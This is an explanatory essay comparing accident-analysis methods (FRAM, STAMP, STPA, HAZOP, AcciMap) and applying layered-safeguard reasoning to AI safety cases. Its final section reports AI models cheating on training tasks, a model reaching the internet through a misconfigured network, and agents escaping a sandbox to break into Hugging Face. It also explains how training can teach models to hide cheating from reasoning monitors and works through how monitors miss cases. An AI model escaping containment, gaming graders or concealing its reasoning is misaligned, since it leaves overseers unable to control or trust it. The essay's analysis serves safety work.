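In the second step, the analyst describes how each output varies. It can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. The next person needs time to check an imprecise output, such as an ambiguous instruction. In the third step, she traces how these variations pass through the couplings and whether they damp or amplify one another. In the last step, she recommends ways to monitor the variations, reduce the harmful ones and encourage the useful ones.

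### Four functions at the solvent tank

Leaving out the alarm and the wall, an analyst could describe the filling of the solvent tank with four functions.

| Function | Output | How it usually varies | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To fill the tank | The level reaches the "nearly full" mark | Early on warm days, when the solvent flows faster | Input to stopping the pump |
| To answer drivers' calls | The operator is free | Late when a call is long | Resource for stopping the pump |
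| To repair the automatic switch | The switch is connected | Late, because technicians wait until the end of the shift | Precondition for filling the tank, though staff often start without it |
| To stop the pump | The pump is free for the next tanker | Late when the operator is busy | Input to unloading the next tanker |

Suppose the level usually reaches the mark after 40 minutes and the tank overflows after 45. On a warm day, these times fall to 36 and 40.5 minutes. A driver rings 30 minutes into each fill. Most calls last 5 minutes, but a few last 12.

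A long call on an ordinary day ends at 42 minutes, which leaves the operator 3 minutes to stop the pump. A short call on a warm day ends at 35 minutes, before the level reaches the mark. But a long call on a warm day ends a minute and a half after the tank is full. Then only the switch can prevent a spill, and if a technician has left it disconnected, the solvent overflows.

Nothing broke, and everybody worked as they usually do. A follower of Reason could fairly call the disconnected switch a hole in a defence, so whether anything failed depends on what counts as a failure, as it did with Leveson's English reactor. The example so far is also only a coincidence, which a fault tree could represent with an AND gate.

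The variations amplify one another only if a loop connects them. Suppose a long call delays the operator and keeps other drivers waiting, so they ring too. Their calls make her free the pump even later, and still more drivers ring. A fault tree would not show this loop. An analyst using FRAM could find it by asking what the drivers do when the pump is late, and the plant could weaken it by showing unloading times on a screen at the gate.

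### Whether FRAM describes a chain of events

Leveson counts FRAM as a chain-of-events model because, in a diagram like the one she drew of the corroded tank, resonance would lie "in the arrow" between one event and the next. She compares FRAM with HAZOP, an established method in which engineers ask what would happen if a flow or a temperature deviated from the design intention. HAZOP deals with deviations instead of failures, but in her view it still describes a chain.

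Hollnagel wrote his handbook before her critique, but it contains points that could be used in a reply. He says that a FRAM model is not a flow model, because its lines show only which functions could affect each other. He also says that an input can start a function without determining the result, which also depends on the function's other aspects and on the surroundings. At the solvent tank, for example, when the level reaches the mark, the operator stops the pump only if she is also off the phone.

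Leveson could correctly answer that the functions fall into an order on any particular day, and that Hollnagel himself calls them "upstream" and "downstream". But his model, like STAMP, can describe one accident as a sequence without being a chain model.

Leveson's more serious objection is to how FRAM divides up a system. She finds FRAM diagrams almost identical to those of SADT, a 1960s technique for specifying a system as a set of connected functions. With either technique, analysts can draw only the connections they know about, but she says accidents often come from connections that nobody understood.

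FRAM's rules can help analysts find connections that people have overlooked. At Moerdijk, releasing gas required an open route to the flare. An analyst who listed this as a condition would have had to ask which function provided it, and could then have found the conflict with the level protection, as an analyst using STPA could have. However, Hollnagel tells analysts to treat technology as stable unless they have reason to think otherwise, so she might have made the level protection a background function and looked no further. She also could not have included a reaction that nobody at Shell expected. Leveson's objection therefore holds for unknown connections, but is weaker for those that somebody could find by asking.

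Leveson also wrote that she had looked for a published example of FRAM applied to a complex real system and found none. By 2008, researchers had already published FRAM analyses of the crashes of Alaska Airlines flight 261 and Comair flight 5191. *FRAM Analysis of a Berthing Accident in a High-Throughput Brazilian Port*, by França, Neves and colleagues, reanalyses the grounding of a ship at night. These analyses show that people can apply FRAM to real accidents, but not that it works better than other methods.

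The history of the name supports another of Leveson's claims, that FRAM must have a model behind it. FRAM first stood for "Functional Resonance Accident Model". Hollnagel (2008) presented the change in *From FRAM (Functional Resonance Accident Model) to FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method)*.

### What a designer would do about the layers

A designer who uses STAMP starts from a constraint, here that the solvent must stay below the rim, and looks for ways to enforce it. She might add an interlock that keeps the pump from running while the switch is disconnected. A designer who uses FRAM starts from how staff normally fill the tank and asks which variations in that work could occur together. She might send drivers' calls to somebody else, or have technicians repair the switch between deliveries.

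The second designer would also notice that an interlock that stopped the pump would give technicians a reason to bypass it, since they already leave the switch disconnected to keep the pump running. FRAM is well suited to finding this kind of interaction, in which a new layer changes how people treat an old one, because the analyst has to learn why people work as they do. Hollnagel suggests asking staff about their daily routines, such as what they do when a tool is missing or somebody interrupts them.

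FRAM is less helpful for deciding how much variation is too much. A 12-minute call is dangerous only because the tank can overflow after 40.5 minutes, and a designer using STAMP would have started from that limit. She could use both methods, using the limit to identify which variations matter.

The two approaches differ more over how far to rely on people. Hollnagel wants designers to preserve useful variation, such as an operator cutting a call short because the pump sounds wrong. He expects that people will mostly anticipate what is coming and compensate for it. Leveson calls this "incredibly optimistic", because a pilot whose engines have all failed may understand the problem and still be unable to solve it. Her case is stronger for rare emergencies, because staff who have never faced one can't have learned from experience how to adjust to it.

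### Repeating an analysis and putting numbers on it

There is little evidence that different analysts would produce the same FRAM model. Hollnagel writes that the method ensures a complete model wherever the analyst starts, but he also tells readers not to worry if their model of preparing instant noodles differs from his. Two different models can both be useful, but if analysts can disagree about such a simple task, a safety team should not take a missing line in one diagram of a chemical plant as evidence that two layers of defence do not interact.

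Researchers usually check a FRAM model by showing it to people who know the work. For *A novel approach to explore Safety-I and Safety-II perspectives*, two researchers built models from 20 video recordings of simulated emergencies involving children, and two colleagues checked them. The team also used the FRAM Model Interpreter, a program that looks for gaps and inconsistencies in a model but cannot confirm that the model is true. Neither check measures repeatability, which would have required the colleagues to build their own models without seeing the first ones.

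As late as 2022, nobody had formally tested whether FRAM analyses were repeatable, but that year researchers tested one model's predictions using forty people in a driving simulator. The model described overtaking with 285 functions, so many that the researchers could test the effects of only two. It predicted fairly well which parts of the driver's behaviour would vary more when the car in front braked and swerved, although it missed some effects. Its predictions were worse when oncoming cars drove faster, and they did not carry over reliably to fog or to overtaking a truck. The researchers concluded that such tests can help calibrate a FRAM model but cannot validate it.

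Hollnagel describes FRAM as more qualitative than quantitative, mostly because there is no accepted way to quantify variability. Other researchers have begun to add numbers. The team that studied the simulated emergencies coded each output by its timing or precision, then used the Interpreter to trace the effects of changing one. *Paediatric mass casualty response through the lens of Functional Resonance Analytical Methodology* compares some timings from a real emergency with those its model produced. In *FRAMalyse*, Grabbe and Du (2025) offer an open tool for calculating characteristics of finished models. These calculations still depend on what the analyst chose to draw, so they do not solve the problem of repeatability.

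Assigning numbers to these variations would also raise the question of whether they are independent again. Suppose one fill in five is fast, one call in ten is long, and the switch is disconnected for one fill in twenty. If these variations are independent, all three coincide once in 1,000 fills. But the plant may also be busiest in warm weather. If one call in four is long on warm days and the switch is disconnected for one fill in ten, all three coincide once in 200 fills. To find out which figure is closer, the plant would have to compare its phone records, repair logs and filling times for the same days.

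## Studies comparing systemic and older methods

Analysts who use systemic methods are supposed to find causes that users of older methods overlook. To test this, researchers have to give the same system to people using different methods and compare what they find, but they have seldom done so. Leveson writes that there have been very few scientific comparisons between STPA and HAZOP, an older hazard analysis method. Of the 26 AcciMap studies that Waterson and colleagues reviewed, only three compared the AcciMap with another method.

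### The Grayrigg derailment

One of the three is Underwood and Waterson's study of a derailment near Grayrigg, in north-west England. On 23 February 2007, an express train ran over a faulty set of points, the movable rails that send a train from one track to another. All nine vehicles left the track and eight went down an embankment. One passenger died and 30 people suffered serious injuries.

Four bars should have held the two movable rails the right distance apart. A joint on one bar failed and the gap beside one rail was too wide, so passing wheels began to hit that rail. The blows broke the remaining bars. Here one failure did lead to the next, as in Heinrich's row of dominoes.

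The inspections failed differently. Five weekly checks between 14 January and 11 February reported no defects. Loosening nuts were hard to see, so repeating the same visual check may have added little. The local track manager had volunteered to do the next check, on 18 February. Staff were scarce and access to the track was limited, so he combined it with his own supervisory inspection and forgot to look at the points. A single lapse therefore seems to have removed two safeguards. The maintenance records wrongly showed the check as done.

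Underwood and Waterson took their facts from the official investigation report. Underwood analysed it with STAMP and with a method the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) had developed from the Swiss cheese model. Waterson drew an AcciMap. They then reviewed each other's results and discussed any disagreements until they reached consensus.

| | ATSB method | AcciMap | STAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
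| Form of the result | One chart with six levels, from the derailment up to the regulator | One chart with five levels | A diagram of the control structure and several other documents, some mainly text |
| What it brought out | Many weak safeguards, and the wide influence on them of how Network Rail, the track's owner, managed maintenance | Management decisions and their consequences, such as access rules that left less time for inspections | What each group was responsible for, and why its decisions were unsafe |
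| What it left out | How missing feedback affected managers | The same, and any influence of national government | Whether risk had grown as Network Rail reorganised after 2002 |
| Time taken | About half as long as STAMP | About half as long as STAMP | About twice as long as either of the others |

No method was clearly best. Underwood and Waterson judged that all three made them examine the whole system, the relationships between its parts, and its behaviour over time. STAMP did this most explicitly, because the analyst has to write down each controller's goals, instructions and feedback. The AcciMap and ATSB charts were easier to read. Underwood and Waterson rated the reliability of STAMP and the ATSB method as moderate and that of the AcciMap as low, but acknowledged that these ratings were subjective. They concluded that the Swiss cheese model remains viable, and that systemic methods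 build on earlier approaches rather than overturn them.

Underwood and Waterson's argument about the Swiss cheese model has a gap. They reason that the ATSB added to Reason's ideas without removing any, so if analysts can apply systems thinking with the ATSB method, they can also do so with the Swiss cheese model. But the ATSB's additions may be what lets analysts apply systems thinking. The ATSB also took its chart format from the AcciMap, so it is unsurprising that the two results look alike. Underwood and Waterson do add the important caveat that analysts should apply Reason's model through a detailed method that encourages systems thinking.

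The verdict also depends on what "systemic" means. The ATSB chart covers everyone from track workers to the regulator, so it is systemic in the sense that Larouzee and Le Coze prefer. It does less well by Hollnagel's test, which requires causes and effects to influence each other, because it did not show that feedback to managers was missing. Researchers disagree about which methods count as systemic. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us about accident* (2019) counts the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System among four widely used systems thinking methods, although its developers based it on Reason's model.

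The Grayrigg study could hardly have shown that one method finds more causes than another, because all three analyses drew on the same report and none could recover facts the investigators had left out. The AcciMap and STAMP analyses did reveal missing information, as Leveson's analysis of the Moerdijk explosion had. In a live investigation, investigators would have asked witnesses about those gaps, and the answers might have led to new causes. A comparison based on a finished report cannot test this possible advantage of systemic methods.

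### The fertiliser plant

HAZOP is short for "hazard and operability study". As Primatech, a process safety company, describes it, a team divides the plant into sections and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to quantities such as flow and temperature. For each deviation, the team lists possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards. For "more level" at the solvent tank, the team would list the overflow as a consequence and the alarm, the switch and the wall as safeguards.

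Jamal, Arif and colleagues (2022) compared HAZOP with STPA on the part of a fertiliser plant that removes carbon dioxide. Before the plant started up, a HAZOP team that included many experts with detailed knowledge of the system had reviewed the design. The team also used a technique similar to layer of protection analysis, and it produced 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. None of the actions covered one of the contributing causes, a missing requirement that a valve supplying seal gas should close when another unit, the methanator, shut down.

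A separate team then applied STPA to the same system. This team did not know about the fire and could use only information from before the plant started operating. According to Leveson, both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves, but only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the incident and the corrections the plant needed. She reports that the STPA team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time. She does not give the number of people or hours for either team, or the number of recommendations the STPA team made.

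Critics of layered models would expect other methods to miss this kind of flaw. An engineer who tested the seal gas valve by itself would have found nothing wrong, because the problem was what the valve should do when another part of the plant shut down. Jamal and colleagues also concluded that the HAZOP had not adequately considered common causes that defeat redundancy, or conflicting commands, as when an automatic system shuts down equipment downstream just as an operator orders a valve to open.

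The people reporting this result have a stake in it. John Thomas, one of Jamal's co-authors, wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson and teaches the method to newcomers, for example in *Introduction to STPA* (2020). The abstract in MIT's list of publications calls the comparison a blind study, and keeping both teams unaware of the flaws was a strength. But the STPA team could also ask specific questions about the system. Leveson says the answers were limited to material from before the plant began operating, but she doesn't say whether the people who gave them knew about the fire. If they did, they could have given hints without meaning to.

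The order of events is a bigger problem than the stake. The STPA team started work after the fire, at a plant where HAZOP had already missed an important flaw, so STPA could not do worse than HAZOP on that flaw.

Suppose HAZOP and STPA each find a serious design flaw 80% of the time, and their misses are independent. In 100 plants with one such flaw each, HAZOP would miss 20. If researchers then applied STPA to those 20 plants, it would find the flaw in 16 of them. STPA would look better because it found 16 flaws that HAZOP missed, although the two methods are equally good. If the engineers had used STPA first, HAZOP would have looked better by the same margin. In a study of a single plant where the first method missed the flaw, the second method has an 80% chance of finding it and looking superior.

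The fertiliser study is more useful as a test of using the two methods together. The STPA analysis identified the valve that the HAZOP team had missed, and a second HAZOP team might have missed it for the same reason. This is some evidence that the methods have different weaknesses, and it supports using STPA after HAZOP more than replacing HAZOP.

Two 2021 reports on trials at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, both co-written by Thomas and summarised in MIT's list, provide similar evidence. In one trial, the commission's staff learned STPA and found real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. In the other, they used CAST and identified causes of past events that other teams had missed. In both, the traditional teams had again done their analyses first. The staff described each method as a suitable complement to the commission's existing work, which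 is a fair reading of these results.

### Scoring without an answer key

A fair comparison needs an independent way to tell which causes on each team's list are real. After Grayrigg, the official investigators named three factors that combined to make the points unsafe, along with many background factors. If an analyst using STAMP adds a cause missing from their report, it could be a discovery or a mistake, and nobody has a complete list to check it against. At the fertiliser plant, the fire provided a partial check by revealing one flaw and its correction, but it could not show which of the teams' other findings were right.

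The number of findings is a poor measure of a method, even when there is no known set of correct findings to check them against. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions, none of which dealt with the valve. STPA also produces long lists, because the analyst questions every control action. A team that called everything dangerous would never miss a hazard, but its plant would spend money on changes that prevented nothing. A proper score would therefore count useless recommendations as well as missed hazards. Neither the Grayrigg study nor Leveson's account of the fertiliser plant counts both.

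Two lists also cannot show how many flaws both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 60 design flaws, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second team has found two-thirds of the first team's flaws. If the teams' misses are independent, it should also have found two-thirds of all the flaws, which puts the total at 75. Together the teams have found 70, so five remain. But if some flaws are hard to find with either method, many more than five could remain with the same two lists. Anyone who uses this calculation to decide when to stop looking assumes that misses are independent, as does an engineer who multiplies miss rates.

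The skill of the analysts can matter as much as the method. Leveson complains, reasonably, that published comparisons usually match experienced HAZOP teams against beginners in STPA, and often use very simple systems. The fertiliser study avoided the mismatch in experience by using experts on both sides. At Grayrigg, however, only one analyst applied each method, so a difference between the AcciMap and the other results could reflect a difference between Waterson and Underwood. They acknowledged that each of them should ideally have applied all three methods independently, but they lacked the resources. In the studies that Waterson and colleagues reviewed, the most common check was for one or more researchers to draw an AcciMap and show it to colleagues. As with FRAM models, this kind of review does not measure repeatability.

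Underwood and Waterson think that nobody can prove the internal validity of the three methods they used, because no single method or investigation could capture everything that happens in a large organisation. They rely on weaker support instead, noting that each method has a recognised theory behind it and has been used in several industries. Wide use doesn't show that a method's users find the right causes, only that they find the method convenient or persuasive.

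None of these comparisons measured whether the methods reduce accidents, which is the most important outcome. MIT's summary of a recent paper by Leveson says that aviation and other industries have used a systems approach "to significantly decrease accident rates". But better engines, navigation and weather forecasts also made flying safer, so the falling accident rate does not show how much any one way of analysing hazards contributed.

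A direct test of whether a method reduces accidents would have to be enormous. Suppose a plant has a major accident once in 1,000 years of operation, and a new method halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 46,000 plant-years in each group, or 2,300 plants using each method for 20 years. Unsurprisingly, nobody has done this, and the lack of such a study counts no more against STPA than against HAZOP. A more practical test would randomly assign trained teams to methods, give them designs with known flaws, and have assessors score the results without knowing which method each team used.

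### Why practitioners keep the older methods

According to *Translating Systems Thinking into Practice*, systemic models are now the most widely accepted, but epidemiological models such as Swiss cheese are arguably still dominant in practice. Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systemic accident analysis*, examined this gap between research and practice. For his thesis, Underwood (2013) interviewed 42 safety professionals about how they learn of, choose and use methods of analysis. He identified lack of validation, analyst bias and limited guidance as possible obstacles to using systemic methods in industry.

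Practitioners have less time than researchers. An investigator may have a company waiting to restart a plant, lawyers asking who was responsible, and other sites that could have the same fault. In the Grayrigg paper, Underwood and Waterson point out that findings can arrive too late to be useful. If STAMP takes twice as long as a method that yields most of the same lessons, an investigator has a good reason not to use it. In the fertiliser study, however, the STPA team used fewer people and less time than the HAZOP team. Both teams were looking for hazards in a design rather than investigating an accident, so both results could be right.

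Investigators also have to explain their findings to people who have never studied accident models. A manager can follow one chart of boxes and arrows more easily than several documents about controllers and constraints. The ATSB reports that its charts help investigators track their progress and explain complicated events to people in the industry. Safety departments also like to sort causes into fixed categories to see whether, for example, missed inspections are becoming more common. Many systemic methods do not yet have such categories for particular industries.

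The older methods are less professionally risky to use because they are familiar. A consultant who needs to win a client's trust may be reluctant to try a new method during a live investigation. Primatech calls HAZOP the most commonly used method of its kind and says that regulators commonly accept it. A chemical company that replaced HAZOP with STPA might have to defend that choice to an inspector before they could discuss the hazards. Using both methods would avoid this problem, and the fertiliser study best supports that option, but the company would have to pay for two analyses.

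## Interacting safeguards in AI safety cases

Companies in several dangerous industries use safety cases to convince others, such as inspectors or their own directors, that their safeguards are good enough. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. AI developers have begun to use them too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable systems should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposes safety cases as one way to do so. Like the owner of the solvent tank, these developers rely on several imperfect safeguards at once, so they too have to ask whether the safeguards could fail together and how they affect one another.

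### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim. For the solvent tank, it might be that filling it with this solvent, with a trained operator on duty, will cause a spill outside the wall less than once in 10,000 years. Narrower claims support it, for example that the alarm brings a response nine times in ten and that the switch works 99 times in 100. Each of these narrower claims needs evidence, such as test logs for the switch.

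In a safety case, the argument is the reasoning that connects the narrower claims to the main one. If an engineer multiplies the layers' miss rates, her argument assumes that the layers fail independently. That assumption needs evidence like anything else in the case, and tests of the alarm alone cannot provide it.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as arguments about deploying a system in a given context. The context can matter as much as the system. At Moerdijk, engineers had set up the automatic controls for normal production, and the reactor exploded during a restart. Similarly, a safety case for a model that answers questions from the public would not cover the same model running code on a company's servers.

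### Layers in developers' own arguments

AI developers layer safeguards because they do not trust any single one. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites this finding and says that safety researchers used to look for one dependable solution but now more often plan to combine several. It notes that Google DeepMind appeals to defence in depth when it discusses misuse, and that OpenAI lists it as a core principle.

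OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, explains how the company uses its layers of protection. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend), the company depends mostly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. Alignment and controls on the surrounding system become more important once the model has wider access. OpenAI says it evaluates at each stage whether the protections are sufficient in combination. The combination is the right thing to evaluate, and a safety case would have to show how OpenAI evaluated it.

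On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases about reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and successful behaviour becomes more common. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three pillars:

- Alignment training should avoid rewarding a model for cheating. Developers check the training data, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and track whether the model recognises that it is in a test.
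- Containment should keep the model inside its sandbox. Developers look for gaps by attacking the sandbox with partly trained versions of the model.
- Monitoring should detect misaligned actions as they happen, alert a person on call, and pause the run automatically before it does harm.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks that doing everything the guidelines list would make OpenAI's AI training far safer, but would still not make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

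In an incident from the same month, monitoring caught a failure of containment, as Reason's accident model suggests a later layer can. A model in training used a misconfigured part of the network to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The incident is evidence from a real failure, but one success cannot show how often monitoring would catch an escape.

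OpenAI also ran the new monitoring on records of a July attack in which its agents escaped from a sandbox and broke into the software platform Hugging Face. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. This is weaker evidence, since the people who improved the monitoring knew about the attack. The records also cannot show how the agents would have reacted if somebody had started to intervene.

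### Seven techniques and how they fail

Dung and Mai examine whether techniques for making a model itself safe would fail under the same conditions. In their example, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if they fail independently, but a risk of 10% if they always fail together.

They compare seven techniques:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more common.
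- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model gives the ratings, using rules that people wrote.
- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that it will outperform its supervisor.
- In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner.
- In representation engineering, researchers find patterns inside a model that go with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
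- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker models, and a new model learns from the combined result.

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They chose seven that might affect many techniques.

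| Failure mode | Techniques prone to it, according to Dung and Mai's table |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay what the technique costs | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; unclear for debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Early in training, a model starts to behave well only to avoid correction | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
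| AI systems collude with one another | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

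RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation fit easily into the way companies already build models, and they share five of the seven failure modes. A developer who used all three would nominally have three layers of defence, but all three could fail at once if people could no longer tell good work from bad.

Dung and Mai conclude that the risk of catastrophe may be much higher than one would estimate by counting techniques, and that developers whose techniques share many failures should proceed more cautiously. They want researchers to favour techniques with unusual weaknesses, often even over more reliable techniques with common ones. They single out Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which would be expensive, and suggest that publicly funded projects might pay for them where private companies would not. They also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve in case conditions change.

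Dung and Mai's most practical suggestion is to combine debate with representation engineering, because most failures that threaten one do not threaten the other. In their table, the two share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation, but it affects six of the seven techniques. As far as they know, nobody has yet built debate into a highly capable general system.

Dung and Mai acknowledge that some of the entries are uncertain. In their table, they list iterated amplification as prone to neither deception nor collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. If it is, it has four failure modes instead of two and is no longer among the techniques with the fewest.

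A list of shared conditions also doesn't measure how often techniques fail together. Suppose people can't judge a model's work in 20% of cases, and two techniques each fail in half of those cases and never otherwise, so each fails in 10% of all cases. If their failures are independent within the difficult cases, both fail in 5% of all cases. If they always fail on the same cases, both fail in 10%. Dung and Mai's table would be the same in both situations. It is useful for deciding which pairs of techniques to test together, but it doesn't provide the joint failure rate that a safety case needs.

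Dung and Mai's comparison covers only techniques that work through training or design. It leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they consider promising additions because both differ so much from the techniques in the table. OpenAI's containment and monitoring therefore offer a kind of diversity that combining RLHF with RLAIF does not, but developers have to measure how much.

### Two filters that each miss 10%

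Suppose a company puts one filter on requests to its chatbot and another on the chatbot's answers. Testers try each filter separately on the same 1,000 harmful requests, and each misses 100. The company multiplies 10% by 10% and claims that 1% of harmful requests get past both filters. But the testers then find that the answer filter missed 60 of the 100 requests that the request filter let through.

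| | Answer filter stops it | Answer filter misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request filter stops it | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Request filter misses it | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The true figure is 6%, six times what the company claimed. Neither separate test was wrong, but the testers also needed to know how the answer filter performed on requests that the request filter had missed. Yang's two language-model judges showed a similar pattern.

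Testing each filter separately can also mislead a company about its progress. The answer filter already catches 40 of the 100 harmful requests that the request filter misses. If engineers improve the request filter so that it stops exactly those 40, its miss rate falls from 10% to 6%, but the same 60 harmful requests still get past both filters.

The same numbers support Dung and Mai's advice about unusual weaknesses. Suppose the company replaced the answer filter with one that misses 20% of harmful cases, including 20% of those the request filter misses. Tested alone, the replacement would miss twice as many harmful cases as the current filter, but behind the request filter it would cut the share that gets through both from 6% to 2%.

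Testing the answer filter on harmful requests that the request filter misses takes many test requests. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, only 100 get past the request filter, and with so few cases the true rate behind the measured 60% could be anywhere from about 50% to 69%. Improving the request filter makes it harder to measure what the answer filter adds. If the request filter missed only one request in 1,000, testers would need about 100,000 harmful requests to find 100 misses.

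OpenAI's monitoring provides some of this evidence. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that quick classifiers first screen a model's internal activity, and a reviewing model examines what they flag. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers cleared, to find what they missed. This check is sensible, but it reveals only the misses that the reviewer can detect. Suppose the classifiers and the reviewer had the same miss rates as the two filters. Of the 100 harmful cases that the classifiers cleared, about five would reach the reviewer, which would flag two. Scaling up from the 5% sample, OpenAI would estimate 40 misses instead of 100. To find the other 60, it would need cases that it already knew to be harmful.

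In the monitoring that OpenAI describes as having four layers, an investigating agent looks at what the reviewer flags and decides whether people need to step in. Outside the random sample, a harmful case reaches a person only if every stage flags it. These layers therefore differ from those in the Swiss cheese model, where one working slice is enough to stop an accident.

If two stages each wrongly clear 10% of harmful cases and their mistakes are independent, 19% of harmful cases never reach a person. If their mistakes overlap as much as those of the two filters, the figure is 14%. Overlap reduces misses here because both stages must flag a case before a person sees it, whereas it increases misses in a row of filters, where any one filter can stop a case. Extra stages are useful because they reduce false alarms. OpenAI seems to have allowed for the harmful cases they miss, since it sets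 the classifiers to flag as much as possible and lets its most advanced training runs skip them and go straight to the reviewer. A developer who multiplied the miss rates of these stages would get 1%, a worse error than assuming independence.

### Training that changes what a monitor sees

The two filters' mistakes are correlated, but neither filter affects the other. Training, however, can affect monitoring by changing what there is for a monitor to detect. This is an interaction, like the one at Moerdijk, where the level protection closed the gas outlet.

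Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat on a task is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing it down.

During reinforcement learning, automated graders score the model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose a grader also reads the model's reasoning and gives a low score whenever the model mentions cheating. The score will rise if the model cheats less, but also if it cheats as often and mentions it less, so training can produce either result or a mixture.

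For example, suppose a model cheats on 100 tasks and mentions it on 90 of them. The monitor catches those 90 and misses 10. After training with this grader, the model cheats on only 40 tasks, but mentions it on only 10 of them. Alignment tests show a 60% improvement. The monitor, which nobody has changed, still catches every mention of cheating, but it now misses 30 cases instead of 10.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, automated graders should therefore not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This deals with the interaction directly. Using a monitor from another company would not solve the problem if that monitor read the same reasoning.

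Developers have not always kept the two apart. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes training runs in which OpenAI accidentally gave graders access to the reasoning, and notes that Anthropic had made a similar mistake. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. Developers therefore have to check for the interaction, though its effect in a particular run may be small.

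Dung and Mai mention a related worry that if developers use representation engineering during training to suppress signs of deception inside a model, the model may learn to deceive more effectively. Their table records this only as a weakness of representation engineering. The same training could also weaken any monitor that looks for those signs, which nobody would see by considering each technique's weaknesses separately.

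### When one safeguard may rely on another

Engineers can allow some connections between safeguards. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) works out when a connection is acceptable in a self-driving car. The car has a machine-learning layer that plans the driving and a simpler safety layer that detects obstacles with lidar, which measures distances using laser light. Engineers can prove that the safety layer will detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The machine-learning layer has no such proof.

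In an earlier design, the safety layer could respond to a dangerous plan only by stopping the car. Bansal and colleagues let it send the machine-learning layer the limits that the plan would break and request a new plan. If the new plan also breaks a limit, the safety layer takes a safe action of its own. They prove that the car's chosen action always satisfies the limits if the safety layer never approves an unsafe action, a safe action is always available, and the car stays within the conditions for which the safety layer's checks are valid.

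The opposite connection, in which a safety layer uses machine-learning output, is riskier because a fault in that output could spread to the layer that is supposed to catch it. Certification standards therefore prohibit safety layers from using unverified machine-learning output. Bansal and colleagues make an exception for information such as lane position. They treat lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output.

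"Independent" here describes how information flows. As with the separate programs in Eckhardt and Lee's model, independence of this kind does not guarantee statistical independence. Lane detection and obstacle detection can use the same sensor data, so dirt on a sensor could cause errors in both.

The analysis also assumes that information never travels in a loop. A training run often contains one, because developers use what the monitor finds to change the training, and the training can then change what the monitor sees. The proof for the car therefore does not carry over to AI training. A developer could still copy the method by listing what each safeguard takes from the others and the conditions under which it may rely on them.

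### Two arguments for one training run

Suppose a developer wants to train a coding agent inside a sandbox with a monitor, and must show that fewer than two tasks in a million will end with the agent escaping the sandbox undetected. The developer could argue this layer by layer, or make a claim about the sandbox and monitor together.

| | Layer by layer | Whole stack |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The agent tries to get out in one task in 1,000 | The same, in tests that the agent does not recognise as tests |
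| Containment | The sandbox fails against one standard attack in 100 | The sandbox fails against one in 100 of the attempts that this agent makes |
| Monitoring | The monitor misses one staged escape in 10 | The monitor misses half of the attempts that get past the sandbox |
| Result | One task in a million | Five tasks in a million |
| What else the developer must show | That the layers fail independently | That it has looked for common causes and interactions, and knows which changes would make the figures out of date |

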